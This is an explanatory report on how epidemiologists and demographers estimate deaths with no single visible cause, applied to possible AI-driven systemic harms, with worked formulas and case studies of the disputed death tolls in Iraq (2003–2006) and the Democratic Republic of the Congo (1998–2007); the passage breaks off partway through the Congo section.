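# Measuring diffuse and delayed deaths caused by AI-driven systemic harms

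## How deaths without a single visible cause are counted

Some causes of death, such as air pollution, act so weakly on so many people that nobody can tell which deaths they produced. Epidemiologists estimate how many people such causes kill by comparing the deaths that happened with the deaths they would have expected without the cause. Demographers do much the same for wars, famines and disasters, in which hunger and untreated illness can kill more people than the event itself. The same problem of identifying which deaths a cause produced now arises with artificial intelligence (AI).

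A death in a driverless car crash is easy to count because there is a police report and usually a news story, and the case can end up in an AI incident database, a public collection of reported harms. Suppose instead that a side effect of AI raises everyone's risk of dying by one percent in a city of a million people, where 8,000 would otherwise have died that year. Eighty more people die, of heart attacks, strokes and pneumonia like the others, and nobody files a report. Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues (2024) explain in *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* that diseases generally carry no mark of their cause, even lung cancer in smokers. No one can therefore pick out the eighty afterwards, so the toll can't be found by adding up death certificates.

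AI could cause deaths of this kind by at least four routes. Data centers use a great deal of electricity, and power stations that burn fossil fuels to supply it emit fine particles. Automation can put people out of work, and they may then lose income or health insurance. Insurers and public agencies use software to help decide who gets medical care or benefits, and a wrong refusal can leave a sick person untreated. People in distress confide in chatbots, whose replies may make suicide more or less likely. The evidence is much better for some of these routes than for others.

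### Exposure that people choose and exposure they do not

In epidemiology, exposure means contact with a possible cause of harm. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) divide exposure to AI into two kinds, using terms from air pollution research. In that field, ambient exposure is the concentration of a pollutant in shared air, and personal exposure is the dose one person takes in. Ambient AI exposure comes from algorithms that rank search results, triage emergency patients or score credit applications. It reaches people who have never opened a chatbot, since an insurer's software may still decide their claims. Personal AI exposure is direct and deliberate use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom or turning to it for comfort.

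Automated refusals are ambient in this sense, while conversations with chatbots are personal. Job losses to automation are also ambient, because workers do not choose them. Pollution from power stations is ambient in the older, literal sense, though Parikh and colleagues were writing about algorithms. They concede that the line between ambient and personal blurs in places. For example, a person who scrolls through health posts picked by an algorithm chose to scroll but did not choose the posts.

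The distinction between personal and institutional exposure to AI determines who can serve as a comparison group. Comparing chatbot users with non-users measures only the effects of personal exposure, since both groups deal with the same insurers and hospital software. The distinction also affects the denominator, the number of people, decisions or conversations used to turn a count of harms into a rate. AI companies have logs only of their own users, and Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these logs to studying smoking with data only on cigarette buyers. Surveys can cover users and non-users alike, and one survey of 1,163 US adults found that 57 percent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. But Parikh and colleagues write that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes.

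### Excess, attributable, indirect and delayed deaths

Excess deaths are the deaths that occurred in a period minus those that would have occurred without the cause under study. *A method for small-area estimation of population mortality* (Checchi, Testa and colleagues, 2022) applies this definition to wars and famines. Nobody can observe the death rate that would have occurred without the cause, which is called the counterfactual baseline. In Afghanistan, decades of war have left no recent peaceful year from which to estimate it.

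Excess deaths are a net toll, because the subtraction offsets the deaths a cause produced with the lives it saved. The result can be negative. Checchi and colleagues mention South Sudanese refugees in Uganda, who died at lower rates than they would have at home. A gross toll counts only the deaths the cause produced. With AI, the two tolls could differ widely, since the same triage software may speed up care for one patient and delay it for another. Software that caused many deaths and prevented as many would have a net toll of zero.

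Researchers estimate attributable deaths by applying a risk measured in earlier studies to the exposed population. *Long-Term Ambient PM2.5 Exposure and Premature Mortality Across of Türkiye* defines its toll as the deaths that would not be expected if fine-particle pollution fell to 5 micrograms per cubic meter, the World Health Organization's guideline, whatever disease the death certificate lists. A calculation that includes only a harmful risk gives a gross toll, which does not subtract any deaths prevented.

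A direct death is caused by the event itself, such as a bomb, while an indirect death happens through an intermediate step such as disease, hunger or lost care. Most deaths from AI-driven systemic harms would be indirect. For war, *Measuring conflict related mortality in ten countries* (Mahgoub and Ferrario, 2025) divides all deaths into baseline and excess deaths, and excess deaths into direct and indirect ones. None of the 69 studies it reviewed defined direct or indirect conflict deaths, and only three of the 43 that covered indirect deaths reported them separately.

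Delayed deaths come months or years after the exposure. Checchi and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis that spreads in a displacement camp and kills people years after the war has ended. A researcher who stops counting early misses such deaths, but counting for a very long time can also hide the harm. Everyone dies exactly once, as *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* points out, so a harmful cause moves deaths earlier without changing their eventual total. If researchers followed a population until its last member had died, they would find zero excess deaths even if the cause had shortened many lives.

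Deaths without a single visible cause are usually measured in years of life lost. This measure also draws attention to what a death toll leaves open, which is how many people died early and by how much. A British government committee estimated that fine particles in 2008 had an effect equivalent to nearly 29,000 deaths in the United Kingdom. According to Rigaud and colleagues, that could mean about six months of life lost per death if pollution hastened every death in the country, or 11.5 years if it contributed to only 29,000 of them.

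### The two formulas

For a population over a given time, the excess is:

Excess deaths = observed deaths − (baseline rate × population × time)

For attributable deaths in one year, when everyone is exposed, researchers use:

Attributable deaths = population × baseline rate × (1 − 1/relative risk)

The relative risk is the death rate of exposed people divided by the rate they would have had without the exposure. If it is 1.05, then out of every 105 deaths among exposed people, 100 would have happened anyway and the other 5, about 4.8 percent, are attributed to the exposure. *National climate action can ameliorate, perpetuate, or exacerbate international air pollution inequalities* calculates the attributable fraction this way to estimate deaths from fine particles.

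"Baseline rate" means different things in the two formulas. In the excess formula it is the rate without the cause, while in the attributable formula it is normally the current rate, with the cause already at work, which is how Rigaud and colleagues explain the term. *Mortality Burden and Years of Life Lost Attributable to Air Pollution*, a study of the Italian region of Liguria, therefore applies its attributable fraction to deaths that actually occurred.

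In the invented city of a million people described earlier, 8 in every 1,000 would die in a year without the cause. The cause raises everyone's risk by 5 percent, and the city records 8,400 deaths. The excess is 8,400 − (0.008 × 1,000,000 × 1) = 400. The attributable formula, with the current rate of 8.4 per 1,000, also gives 1,000,000 × 0.0084 × (1 − 1/1.05) = 400. Mistakenly using the rate without the cause, 8 per 1,000, would give 381.

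The formulas give different results when the cause also saves lives. If it prevents 150 deaths that year by some other mechanism, the city records 8,250 deaths, and excess deaths fall to 250, the net toll. The attributable formula still gives about 393, close to the gross toll of 400, because it uses only the relative risk for the harmful effect.

Often only some people are exposed. For that case, Rigaud and colleagues give the version known as Levin's formula, in which the attributable share of all deaths is P(RR − 1) / (1 + P(RR − 1)), where P is the exposed share of the population and RR the relative risk. If a tenth of the city faced a risk 50 percent higher and everyone else faced no added risk, the share would again be 0.05/1.05 and the toll again 400. The same total can therefore come from a mild exposure of everybody or a severe exposure of a few.

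*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) discusses two ways to misread attributable deaths. One is to add up the deaths attributed to separate causes. A heart attack may need both high blood pressure and high cholesterol, so it can be counted under both, and the shares can sum to more than 100 percent. The other is to treat attributable deaths as avoidable, which is correct only if some intervention could remove the risk and change nothing else. Switching off a flawed triage program, for instance, would bring back the errors of whatever it replaced.

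### Where the numbers come from

A death registry, an official record of individual deaths, is the best source where it is complete. It provides the observed deaths for the excess formula, and its records from earlier years can be used to build a baseline. Registries often deteriorate in wars, when hospitals and their records are destroyed. Even a good registry can be wrong about causes. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* matched US death records for 2015 with The Counted, a list of killings by police based on news reports. Only about 45 percent of the matched deaths had the official code for that cause. Analysts therefore often count deaths from all causes together. *Beyond death counts* describes how they did this for Covid-19, when cause-of-death statistics were too low.

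Where there is no working registry, interviewers can ask a sample of households who has died. They need a list of places to sample from, safe access to those places and a population figure to scale up the results. Most such surveys use cluster sampling, in which teams choose places first and then neighboring households within each. The standard humanitarian survey that Checchi and colleagues describe covers 300 to 1,000 households in 20 to 30 clusters and asks about the previous three to six months. A survey of this size records few deaths. With 600 households of five people, a four-month recall period and the median death rate from their Nigerian surveys, 0.55 per 10,000 people per day, interviewers would hear of about 20. Chance alone could put the count anywhere from 11 to 29, and clustering widens the range because neighbors tend to share the same dangers. Families also forget dates or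 don't mention infants who died, and the survey misses households that have died out or scattered.

List matching estimates how many deaths are missing from every list. Two independent lists of the same deaths should overlap a lot if both are nearly complete and only a little if both are patchy. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the two-list formula, in which the total is the length of one list times the length of the other, divided by the number of names on both. Lists of 600 and 500 with 300 names in common imply 1,000 deaths, of which 200 are on neither list.

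Estimating total deaths from the overlap between lists assumes that the lists are independent. If a death known to the police is also more likely to appear on the hospital's list, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* adds that nobody can test this assumption directly, although three or more lists allow some correction. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of Yemen, where many people share the same names, notes that missed matches push the estimate up and false matches push it down. If 300 matches give an estimate of 1,000 deaths, missing 50 of them would raise it to 1,200. A more basic obstacle for AI is that someone must first have recognized each listed death as caused by AI.

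An exposure-response model estimates deaths without identifying individual ones. It combines the population's exposure and current death rate with an exposure-response function, which gives the rise in risk for each added unit of exposure and usually comes from studies that followed large groups for years. The study of Türkiye uses a relative risk of 1.08 for every 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter. With that function, an extra 0.1 microgram per cubic meter would kill roughly six people a year in the invented city. No registry could reveal six extra deaths among 8,400, so the estimates for data centers use models of this type.

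The output of such a model depends entirely on what researchers put into it. *Does climate adaptation policy deliver a health dividend?* calls its modeled toll an accounting quantity and notes that better medical care could not change it, because the formula does not include care. The choice of function also matters. Rigaud and colleagues cite a review in which the estimated impact of fine particles in Europe changed by a factor of two depending on which of two large studies the function came from. No such function is available for chatbots, because the relation between dose and response is still unknown.

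In a natural experiment, some people are exposed and others are not, for reasons unrelated to their health. Researchers commonly compare changes over time in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. If the death rate rises from 8.0 to 8.6 per 1,000 in a region that adopts a system and from 8.0 to 8.2 in a region that does not, the estimated effect is 0.4 per 1,000, or 400 deaths per million people. This works only if the regions would otherwise have followed the same trend and nothing else changed in just one of them. Parikh and colleagues suggest using new AI laws or changes to a platform's safety filters as natural experiments. They also note that an unexposed group may be hard to find, because a single model update can reach millions of people at once wherever they live, and one person's use can alter what an algorithm shows to others.

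### What a confidence interval covers

Most estimates come with a 95 percent confidence interval. If researchers repeated a study many times on fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value, provided the method was sound. The interval usually reflects sampling error, the chance variation in which households or deaths end up in the data. According to Rigaud and colleagues, it does not account for errors in measuring exposure, a wrongly shaped exposure-response function or a hidden third factor that drives both exposure and death. Researchers can widen an interval to cover some of these problems, but rarely all of them. In *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025) modeled deaths in the Gaza war and included uncertainty about the share of deaths reported, but had to leave out uncertainty about the baseline.

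The choice of baseline can change an estimate of excess deaths by more than the uncertainty interval covers. Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, applied different baselines to the same death records from 26 countries. One method took the average of the five previous years, and others let the existing trend continue. In Lithuania, where death rates had been falling, the plain average set the baseline too high and made the age-adjusted excess for 2020 nearly four times smaller. Lithuania ranked eleventh for excess mortality with that baseline and first when the baseline followed the trend. *Statistical vs. Deep Learning Models for Estimating Substance Overdose Excess Mortality* (2025) puts excess US overdose deaths in 2020–2023 at about 74,000, 103,000 or 143,000, depending on which of three models projects the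 earlier trend. The paper prefers the lowest figure because that model did best on 2019 data, but it calls the assumption that the trend would have continued untestable.

Comparisons of excess mortality between countries tend to be more robust than estimates of each country's total. *Estimation of Excess Mortality in Germany During 2020-2022* cites an analysis in which the choice of reference years greatly changed the size of each country's excess but left the ranking mostly intact. A single country's rank can still change a lot, as Lithuania's did.

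A larger population makes chance matter less, but it does not reduce the error from a wrong baseline. In the city of a million, chance alone would move the yearly count by about 175 deaths either way, so an excess of 400 would stand out and one of 80 would not. In a country of 100 million with the same rates, the excess of 400 would become 40,000 and chance would move the count by only about 1,750 either way, but a baseline that was wrong by 0.2 deaths per 1,000 people would shift the estimate by 20,000. To deal with this, Checchi and colleagues calculate the toll under a best-case and a worst-case baseline as well as the one they think most likely.

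## Iraq, 2003–2006: household surveys against counts from press reports

A coalition led by the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. Published death tolls for roughly the next forty months differ by a factor of more than ten. *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2006) estimated 654,965 excess deaths, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 392,979 to 942,636. The Iraq Family Health Survey Study Group estimated 151,000 violent deaths, with a range from 104,000 to 223,000, in *Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006*, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in January 2008. Iraq Body Count, a British project that compiles reports of civilians killed, had recorded 47,668 violent deaths for the same months.

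No registry could show which figure was closest. Iraqi offices kept issuing death certificates, but the war disrupted efforts to add them up, and the totals had been incomplete even before the war. *The Human Cost of the War in Iraq* (Burnham, Doocy and colleagues, 2006), a companion report for general readers, notes that the government documented fewer than 40,000 deaths in 2002, when about 120,000 were expected.

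### Three ways of counting

Eight Iraqi doctors conducted the *Lancet* survey house to house between May and July 2006. They aimed for 50 clusters of 40 households each, but three clusters turned out to be in the wrong provinces and were dropped, leaving 47 clusters with 1,849 households and 12,801 people. The doctors asked about everyone who had been born, died or moved since January 2002, so families had to recall events from up to four and a half years earlier. They reported 629 deaths, 82 from before the invasion and 547 from after it. The doctors asked for a death certificate in 545 cases, and families produced one in 501, which is 92 percent of the cases in which the doctors asked and 80 percent of all the deaths.

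Iraqi ministries ran the Family Health Survey in 2006 and 2007 with the World Health Organization (WHO). It was much larger and sampled fewer households per cluster, with ten in each. Interviewers reached 971 of 1,086 clusters and 9,345 households, where 61,636 people lived. They asked about deaths since June 2001 and recorded the cause the family gave. Families reported 1,325 deaths between January 2002 and June 2006. Interviewers could not safely visit the other 115 clusters, most of them in Anbar and Baghdad, where the violence was worst.

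Iraq Body Count tallies documented deaths, without sampling, scaling up or comparing them with a baseline. Its staff search news reports, and at least two of them review each entry. The economist Michael Spagat (2024) adds in *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* that the project also uses records from morgues, hospitals, aid groups and the US military. One entry may cover all the violent deaths recorded by the Baghdad morgue in a month.

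### From death rates to a toll

The *Lancet* figure is easy to reconstruct with the excess formula. The survey found a crude death rate of 5.5 per 1,000 people per year before the invasion (interval 4.3 to 7.1) and 13.2 after it (10.9 to 16.1). The 16 provinces that it covered had 26,112,353 people. Over forty months:

26,112,353 × (0.0132 − 0.0055) × 40/12 ≈ 670,000

The published figure is about 2 percent lower because the team used modeled rates for three shorter periods. Interviewers were told of 300 violent deaths after the invasion, and the survey's estimate of violent deaths is 601,027, so each reported death represents about 2,000. Spagat points out that one cluster lists 24 violent deaths in July 2006, after the period the survey was meant to cover. Those deaths add about 50,000 to the estimate.

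The Family Health Survey reached its total in more steps. The raw rate of violent death was 0.80 per 1,000 per year. To adjust for clusters it could not visit, the study group used Iraq Body Count's distribution of deaths among provinces, which raised the rate to 1.09. It then assumed that families had left out 35 percent of deaths, which raised the rate to about 1.67 (1.09/0.65). Applying that rate to 27.1 million people over forty months gives its total of 151,000.

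### How much of the gap is definition

The 655,000 estimate includes excess deaths from every cause, so comparing it with 151,000 exaggerates the disagreement. Burnham and colleagues attributed 601,027 of those deaths to violence (426,369 to 793,663), which is the figure comparable to 151,000. Using it narrows the gap by only about 54,000 deaths.

The correction is bigger if both surveys count all excess deaths. In the Family Health Survey, the rate of non-violent death rose from 3.07 to 4.92 per 1,000. The Iraq Family Health Survey Study Group never published a total for excess deaths, but the same arithmetic gives about 167,000 additional non-violent deaths. Adding the violent deaths brings the total to roughly 320,000, about half the *Lancet* total. The study group warned that families may have forgotten older deaths more often than recent ones, which would make the rise look larger than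 it was.

The Family Health Survey and the *Lancet* survey differ on non-violent deaths mostly in their baselines, the death rates before the invasion. The pre-invasion rate of non-violent deaths was 3.07 per 1,000 in the Family Health Survey and 5.4 in the *Lancet* survey. Their figures for the period after the invasion are close, at 372 and 416 non-violent deaths a day.

Iraq Body Count's figure also leaves out combatants. The *Lancet* survey did not separate fighters from civilians, because asking could have put its interviewers in danger. Spagat added combatants from other records to the Iraq Body Count figures and arrived at about 77,000 violent deaths by mid-2006.

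That still leaves violent tolls of 601,000, 151,000 and 77,000. The sources also disagree about how the violence changed over time. According to the study group's comparison, the *Lancet* data imply 231 violent deaths a day in the first year or so, 491 in the next period and 925 in the last. The Family Health Survey gives 128, 115 and 126 for the same periods, and Iraq Body Count gives 43, 32 and 55. If 925 were right, the Family Health Survey would have missed 87 percent of violent deaths in the last period and Iraq Body Count more than 90 percent, which the study group thought highly improbable.

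### Few clusters

Interviewing neighbors makes a survey less precise, and statisticians express the loss as a design effect. Burnham and colleagues calculated a design effect of 1.6 for the 2006 survey, so its 1,849 households gave about the same precision as 1,150 chosen independently.

A 2004 survey by much the same team shows how much one cluster can change a result. About half of all the violent deaths it recorded came from one of its 33 clusters, in Falluja. The researchers left that cluster out and estimated 98,000 excess deaths, with an interval from 8,000 to 194,000. They later took the 2006 survey as confirmation of this estimate because it gave 112,000 for the same period. Spagat disputes this, since the 2004 clusters all seem to have been along a few primary roads, with none in seven provinces.

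The small number of clusters makes the *Lancet* estimate less certain, but chance in the choice of clusters is unlikely to explain the gap between it and the Family Health Survey's estimate. The usual methods can give intervals that are too narrow when a few clusters hold most of the deaths, so Spagat also reports a wider interval from the statisticians Rosenblum and van der Laan, from about 290,000 to 990,000. Even its lower end is above 223,000, the top of the Family Health Survey's range. A systematic error in at least one of the surveys is a much more likely explanation.

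### Main streets

One possible explanation for the difference is the way the *Lancet* team picked houses. In 2004 it used GPS, but interviewers feared that people would mistake the device for a remote detonator or a tool for marking air strike targets. In 2006 the team instead chose a main street at random, then a residential street that crossed it, then a starting house, and continued to neighboring houses until it had 40 households.

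Streets close to main roads may see more bombs and gunfire than back streets. *Sampling bias in systems with structural heterogeneity and limited internal diffusion* (2008) models how this could bias a survey. The model assumes that people in a war mostly stay near home. If they moved freely around town, everyone would face the same dangers and the choice of streets would hardly matter. With the values chosen for Iraq, the model gives a threefold overestimate. A third of 601,027 is about 200,000, which is within the Family Health Survey's range, so a bias of this size could reconcile the two surveys without any other error.

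The factor of three depends on assumptions that nobody has measured. The assumption about movement looks doubtful, since nine in ten of the people killed violently were men, and Burnham and colleagues note that men of fighting age traveled and worked away from home more. The regional pattern doesn't fit neatly either. A bias toward main streets should have raised the Baghdad figure too, but Straight Statistics' *How many have died in Iraq?* reports that in Baghdad and the south the *Lancet* figures roughly matched those of another large survey, and that they differed elsewhere.

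In the companion report, the researchers replied in general terms that every household had an equal chance of selection. The procedure in the *Lancet* paper did not guarantee that, because a house far from any street that crossed a main street had little or no chance. The paper acknowledged that interviewers might have been drawn, knowingly or not, to badly affected houses, but found no evidence of this.

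### Data integrity and the 2009 censure

Other critics doubted the interviews themselves. Straight Statistics summarizes Spagat's argument that 40 interviews a day was implausible in a country where travel was dangerous. The *Lancet* paper states that a team of four could usually finish a cluster of 40 households in a day, which is ten for each interviewer working alone or twenty for each pair. Spagat also cites evidence that some of the data were fabricated. Iraq Body Count (2007) was concerned that households had in effect selected themselves, after teams gave long explanations at the first house and word spread along the street. Only 15 households refused and 16 were absent, which left little room for selection among the houses the teams approached.

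The researchers' main defense was that families could produce death certificates for most of the deaths they reported, so they could not easily have invented them. The certificates are good evidence that people died, but they would not correct for a sample drawn from unusually violent streets. Critics could also ask why the government had not registered several hundred thousand violent deaths if families had certificates for them. The companion report says that local offices issued certificates while the central tabulation broke down, and that officials may have manipulated the totals.

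In February 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham after an eight-month inquiry. History News Network's *Public-Opinion Researchers Censure Hopkins Scholar Over Findings on Iraqi Deaths* reports that Burnham, who was not a member, refused to cooperate and withheld basic information such as the wording of the questions. The association's president said that such refusals violate "the fundamental standards of science." The association censured him over disclosure and did not rule on whether the death toll was wrong.

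Johns Hopkins, Burnham's own university, penalized him in the same month because interviewers had recorded respondents' names, although the protocol and the published paper said they would not. According to Daily Research News Online's *Iraqi Death Toll Researcher Barred* (2009), the school of public health barred him from leading research on human subjects for five years but stood by the results. Its review did not cover the sampling or the statistics, and Spagat writes that the university never investigated the evidence of fabrication. An independent check of the original interviews would have done much to settle whether any were fabricated.

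Politicians had dismissed the survey's estimate as too high. *Counting the dead and making the dead count* quotes a British minister, Lord Triesman, who told Parliament in 2006 that the toll was "significantly higher than other estimates." That difference alone does not show that the survey's method was flawed. A letter to *The Lancet*, quoted in Pacific Standard's *Counting the Dead Freighted with Controversy, Part 2*, complained that the same policymakers had applauded studies elsewhere that used identical methods.

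### Doubts about the government survey

The Family Health Survey had problems that would make its toll too low. Its interviewers worked for the Iraqi state, which was a party to the conflict, and a family that blamed the security forces for a killing had reason to hide it or report it as an illness. If some families did report violent deaths as illness, that would help explain why the non-violent death rate rose by 60 percent in this survey but hardly at all in the *Lancet* survey until 2006. The rise could equally have come from families forgetting deaths before the war, as the study group suggested, and the published data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

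There is clear evidence that families left deaths out. Before the invasion, the survey's death rates for adults were 2.0 per 1,000 for men and 0.8 for women, while WHO's estimates for neighboring Syria and Jordan were 4.2 and 2.8. The correction for this is shaky because the study group took it largely from a demographic method that compares the ages of the dead with the ages of the living. That method requires a stable population, and Iraq had mass emigration. Spagat argues that the adjustment for unvisited clusters was also too large, because the press covers Baghdad better than other places. Together the two adjustments double the toll, which would otherwise be about 73,000.

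The study group pointed out that its results were close to Iraq Body Count's on how deaths were divided among provinces. It placed 54 percent of deaths in Baghdad, compared with 60 percent for Iraq Body Count and only 26 percent for the *Lancet* survey. But it had used Iraq Body Count's data to fill in the missing Baghdad clusters, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In WHO's *New study estimates 151 000 violent Iraqi deaths since 2003 invasion* (2008), Mohamed Ali, a WHO statistician who worked on the survey, says that without full death registration, household surveys are "the best we can do."

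### The 2013 survey

*Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues, 2013) reports a new survey by a team that included Burnham. The team drew 100 clusters of 20 households, twice as many clusters as the 2006 survey, and chose each starting house from satellite images, which avoided the main-street problem. Two clusters later dropped out. Interviews took place in mid-2011 and covered more than ten years. The crude death rate was 2.89 per 1,000 before the war (1.56 to 4.04) and 4.55 during it (3.74 to 5.27), which gave an estimate of 405,000 excess deaths by mid-2011, with an interval of 48,000 to 751,000.

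Household surveys cannot interview families who have left the country, a problem that also affects the Gaza survey. Hagopian and colleagues therefore estimated that 374,532 households had emigrated, assumed that about 15 percent of them had lost someone, and added 55,805 deaths. This brought their total to 461,000, which their summary gave as "about half a million". In 2017 Spagat and van Weezel objected, in *Half a million excess deaths in the Iraq war*, that nearly 100,000 of the half million came from rounding and from treating deaths as excess deaths. They are right about the migration figure, which includes people who would have died anyway. They also found that the uncertainty interval for non-violent excess deaths extends well below zero, so the data cannot show whether the war raised deaths from illness.

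The new survey was hard to reconcile with the old one because it found fewer excess deaths in eight years than the *Lancet* survey had found in little more than three, and its pre-war death rate was about half as high. In Slate's *New study estimates half a million casualties from Iraq war* (2013), a co-author said the team was not sure why the pre-war rates differed. She suggested differences in sampling, the departure of families who had suffered more violence, and fading memory. The paper also acknowledges that its methods may have avoided biases that overrepresented deaths in the 2004 and 2006 surveys, a notable concession from a group that included Burnham. Its one piece of evidence for the older survey is a map of Baghdad on which the 2006 clusters show no particular tendency to lie where civilian deaths were densest, though a map at that scale can't rule out bias between one street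 and the next.

Spagat has put the sources on the same footing, with the same population figures and combatants included throughout. These are his estimates of violent deaths from March 2003 to the middle of 2006:

| Source | Violent deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hagopian and colleagues, household deaths with a certificate | 62,000 | 35,000–94,000 |
| Hagopian and colleagues, deaths of siblings | 71,000 | 50,000–95,000 |
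| Family Health Survey, unadjusted | 73,000 | not available |
| Iraq Body Count plus combatants | 77,000 | not available |
| Hagopian and colleagues, all household deaths | 110,000 | 67,000–160,000 |
| Family Health Survey, adjusted | 150,000 | 110,000–230,000 |
| Burnham and colleagues | 670,000 | 440,000–930,000 |

On this evidence, the *Lancet* figure for violent deaths was very probably several times too high. Researchers still dispute whether the cause was a biased choice of streets, an unlucky draw of clusters or bad data, and the answer would matter a great deal to anyone planning another survey. The lower figures agree with one another, but the true number is less certain than that, because forgotten deaths and vanished families would lower every survey's estimate. The lowest figures come from the survey that asked people to remember furthest back. The number of excess deaths from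 other causes remains almost unknown, with estimates from around zero to well over 100,000.

### How press reports miss deaths

Reporters can cover only some of the killings in a war, and they are more likely to hear of a car bomb in a market than of a single shooting. Hagopian and colleagues asked a *New York Times* correspondent why the paper had not reported the murder of a medical school dean in Baghdad. He replied that there were assassinations every day and "we cannot cover them all." Reporters are also more likely to miss killings elsewhere in the country, because most correspondents work from the capital and roads outside it may be closed.

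Press coverage can also get worse as violence rises. A study cited by Burnham and colleagues found that in Guatemala between 1960 and 1990, newspapers reported more than half of political killings in quiet years and less than 5 percent in the bloodiest. If the reported share falls, a press count can stay flat while deaths climb. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) cites similar work on Syria by Price and colleagues, who found that changes in the recorded toll may reflect changes in reporting more than changes in the war.

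Editors' interests also affect the record. *Reporting Iraqi civilian fatalities in a time of war* covers five years of articles in 11 US newspapers, of which 7,151 described coalition deaths and 4,445 described Iraqi civilian deaths. In four Middle Eastern newspapers, the numbers were 495 and 923. These figures count articles, not deaths, but they show whose deaths each press was more likely to report.

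A 2010 leak of US military records, the Iraq War Logs, made it possible to check how complete the press-based count was. Hagopian and colleagues cite a comparison in which Iraq Body Count had captured fewer than one in four of the deaths in the logs. If the two lists were independent, the project would have found less than a quarter of all civilian deaths, and its count of 47,668 would imply a total of more than about 190,000. That is well above most of the figures in the table. The calculation is rough, since the logs extend to 2009, large bombings tend to reach both lists, and vague entries are easy to mismatch. Still, it is a reason not to treat the agreement between Iraq Body Count and the lower survey figures as proof that the press found nearly everyone.

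Press counts remain useful for naming victims and dating events, and Mahgoub and Ferrario found that 14 of the 23 databases of conflict deaths they reviewed drew on media reports. But Iraq Body Count records only violent deaths, so it would omit a diabetic who died because the pharmacy had closed, however thorough the reporters were. News-based databases of AI incidents likewise miss deaths that nobody connects with an algorithm, because reporters have no reason to cover them.

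## Democratic Republic of the Congo, 1998–2007: a toll that depended on the baseline

The dispute over deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was mainly about how many people would have died without the war, whereas the dispute over Iraq was mainly about surveys that found different numbers of deaths. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organization, estimated 5.4 million excess deaths in the Congo between August 1998 and April 2007. Critics applied a different baseline to the death rates from the IRC's own national surveys and got a toll about two-thirds lower for the years those surveys covered.

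The war began in August 1998 and drew in the armies of several other African countries. It formally ended in December 2002, but fighting continued in five eastern provinces. Congo had last held a census in 1984 and had no working death registry, so researchers had to estimate the number of deaths, the population and the baseline death rate.

### Five surveys and a running total

The IRC carried out five household mortality surveys between 2000 and 2007. The first two covered only the east and the other three the whole country. The IRC raised its running total of excess deaths with each new survey, from 1.7 million to 2.5, 3.3, 3.9 and finally 5.4 million.

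Few of these people died by violence. In 2001 the International Rescue Committee's *Mortality in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo* put violent deaths at 350,000 and other war deaths at more than 2 million. In the last survey, families attributed 14 of 2,899 reported deaths to violence. The main causes they reported were malaria and other fevers, diarrhea, chest infections, tuberculosis and newborn conditions. Children under five made up 19 percent of the people surveyed but 47 percent of the dead.

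Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues, in *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, describe how that last survey worked. Interviewers visited 14,000 households in 700 clusters and asked about deaths from January 2006 to April 2007. They found a crude death rate of 2.2 per 1,000 people per month, or about 26 per 1,000 per year. For the baseline the IRC borrowed the average for sub-Saharan Africa, which it put at 1.5 per month in the earlier surveys and 1.4 in this one. Since nobody knew how many people lived in Congo, the team took the median of ten published figures, 59.9 million. The excess over sixteen months is then roughly:

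59,900,000 × (0.0022 − 0.0014) × 16 ≈ 767,000

The published figure is 727,000 because the team calculated each region separately. No survey covered the twenty months before January 2006, so the team averaged the rates from the surveys on either side, which added another 735,000 deaths. Of the 5.4 million deaths, 2.1 million came after the formal end of the war.

The measured rate could be wrong in either direction. Interviewers found nobody to talk to in more than a fifth of households and went to a neighbor instead. A small check during the 2002 survey had found 43 percent higher mortality in such households, which suggests an undercount. But the sixteen months covered included two rainy seasons, when more people die of malaria.

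### What the critics changed

In January 2010 the Human Security Report Project, a research group at Simon Fraser University in Canada, published a critique of the IRC's toll. Spagat describes the critique in detail in *Estimating the Human Costs of War* and agrees with its conclusions.

The project objected that the IRC's first two reports projected the results of eleven small surveys, in eight places not chosen at random, onto the whole of eastern Congo. The 2000 report also gave too much weight to one tiny area with an exceptionally high death rate. Even if the places had been a random sample, correct weighting would have halved the estimate. The project concluded that these data could not support any regional toll for August 1998 to March 2001, the period to which the IRC dated 2.5 million deaths, nearly half of its final total. The toll for the early war is therefore unknown, but these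 objections give no reason to think it was small. In the five eastern provinces, the early surveys found 5.4 deaths per 1,000 per month and the 2002 survey found 3.5. Conditions may have improved, or the first places surveyed may have been unusually bad.

The later surveys did cover the country, so the project accepted their death rates and recalculated the excess for May 2001 to April 2007. It argued that even without the war, Congo would not have matched the sub-Saharan average after decades of misrule under President Mobutu. It therefore raised the baseline from 1.5 to 2.0, the rate the IRC had measured in western Congo, where there had been much less fighting. This reduced the excess for those six years from 2.8 million to just under 900,000. The lower figure is often compared with 5.4 million, but it excludes the first 33 months of the war, so it should be compared with 2.8 million.

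### Half a death per thousand per month

The project's baseline is higher than the IRC's by half a death per 1,000 people per month, which sounds trivial. For 60 million people it comes to 30,000 deaths a month, and six years have 72 months:

60,000,000 × 0.0005 × 72 = 2,160,000

That is close to the published reduction of about 1.9 million. The effect is so large because the excess is a small difference between two large numbers. At the measured rate of 2.2, about 9.5 million people would die in six years. With a baseline of 1.5, 6.5 million of those deaths would be expected anyway, which leaves an excess of 3.0 million. Raising the baseline by a third, to 2.0, increases the expected deaths to 8.6 million and cuts the excess by more than two-thirds, to 0.9 million.

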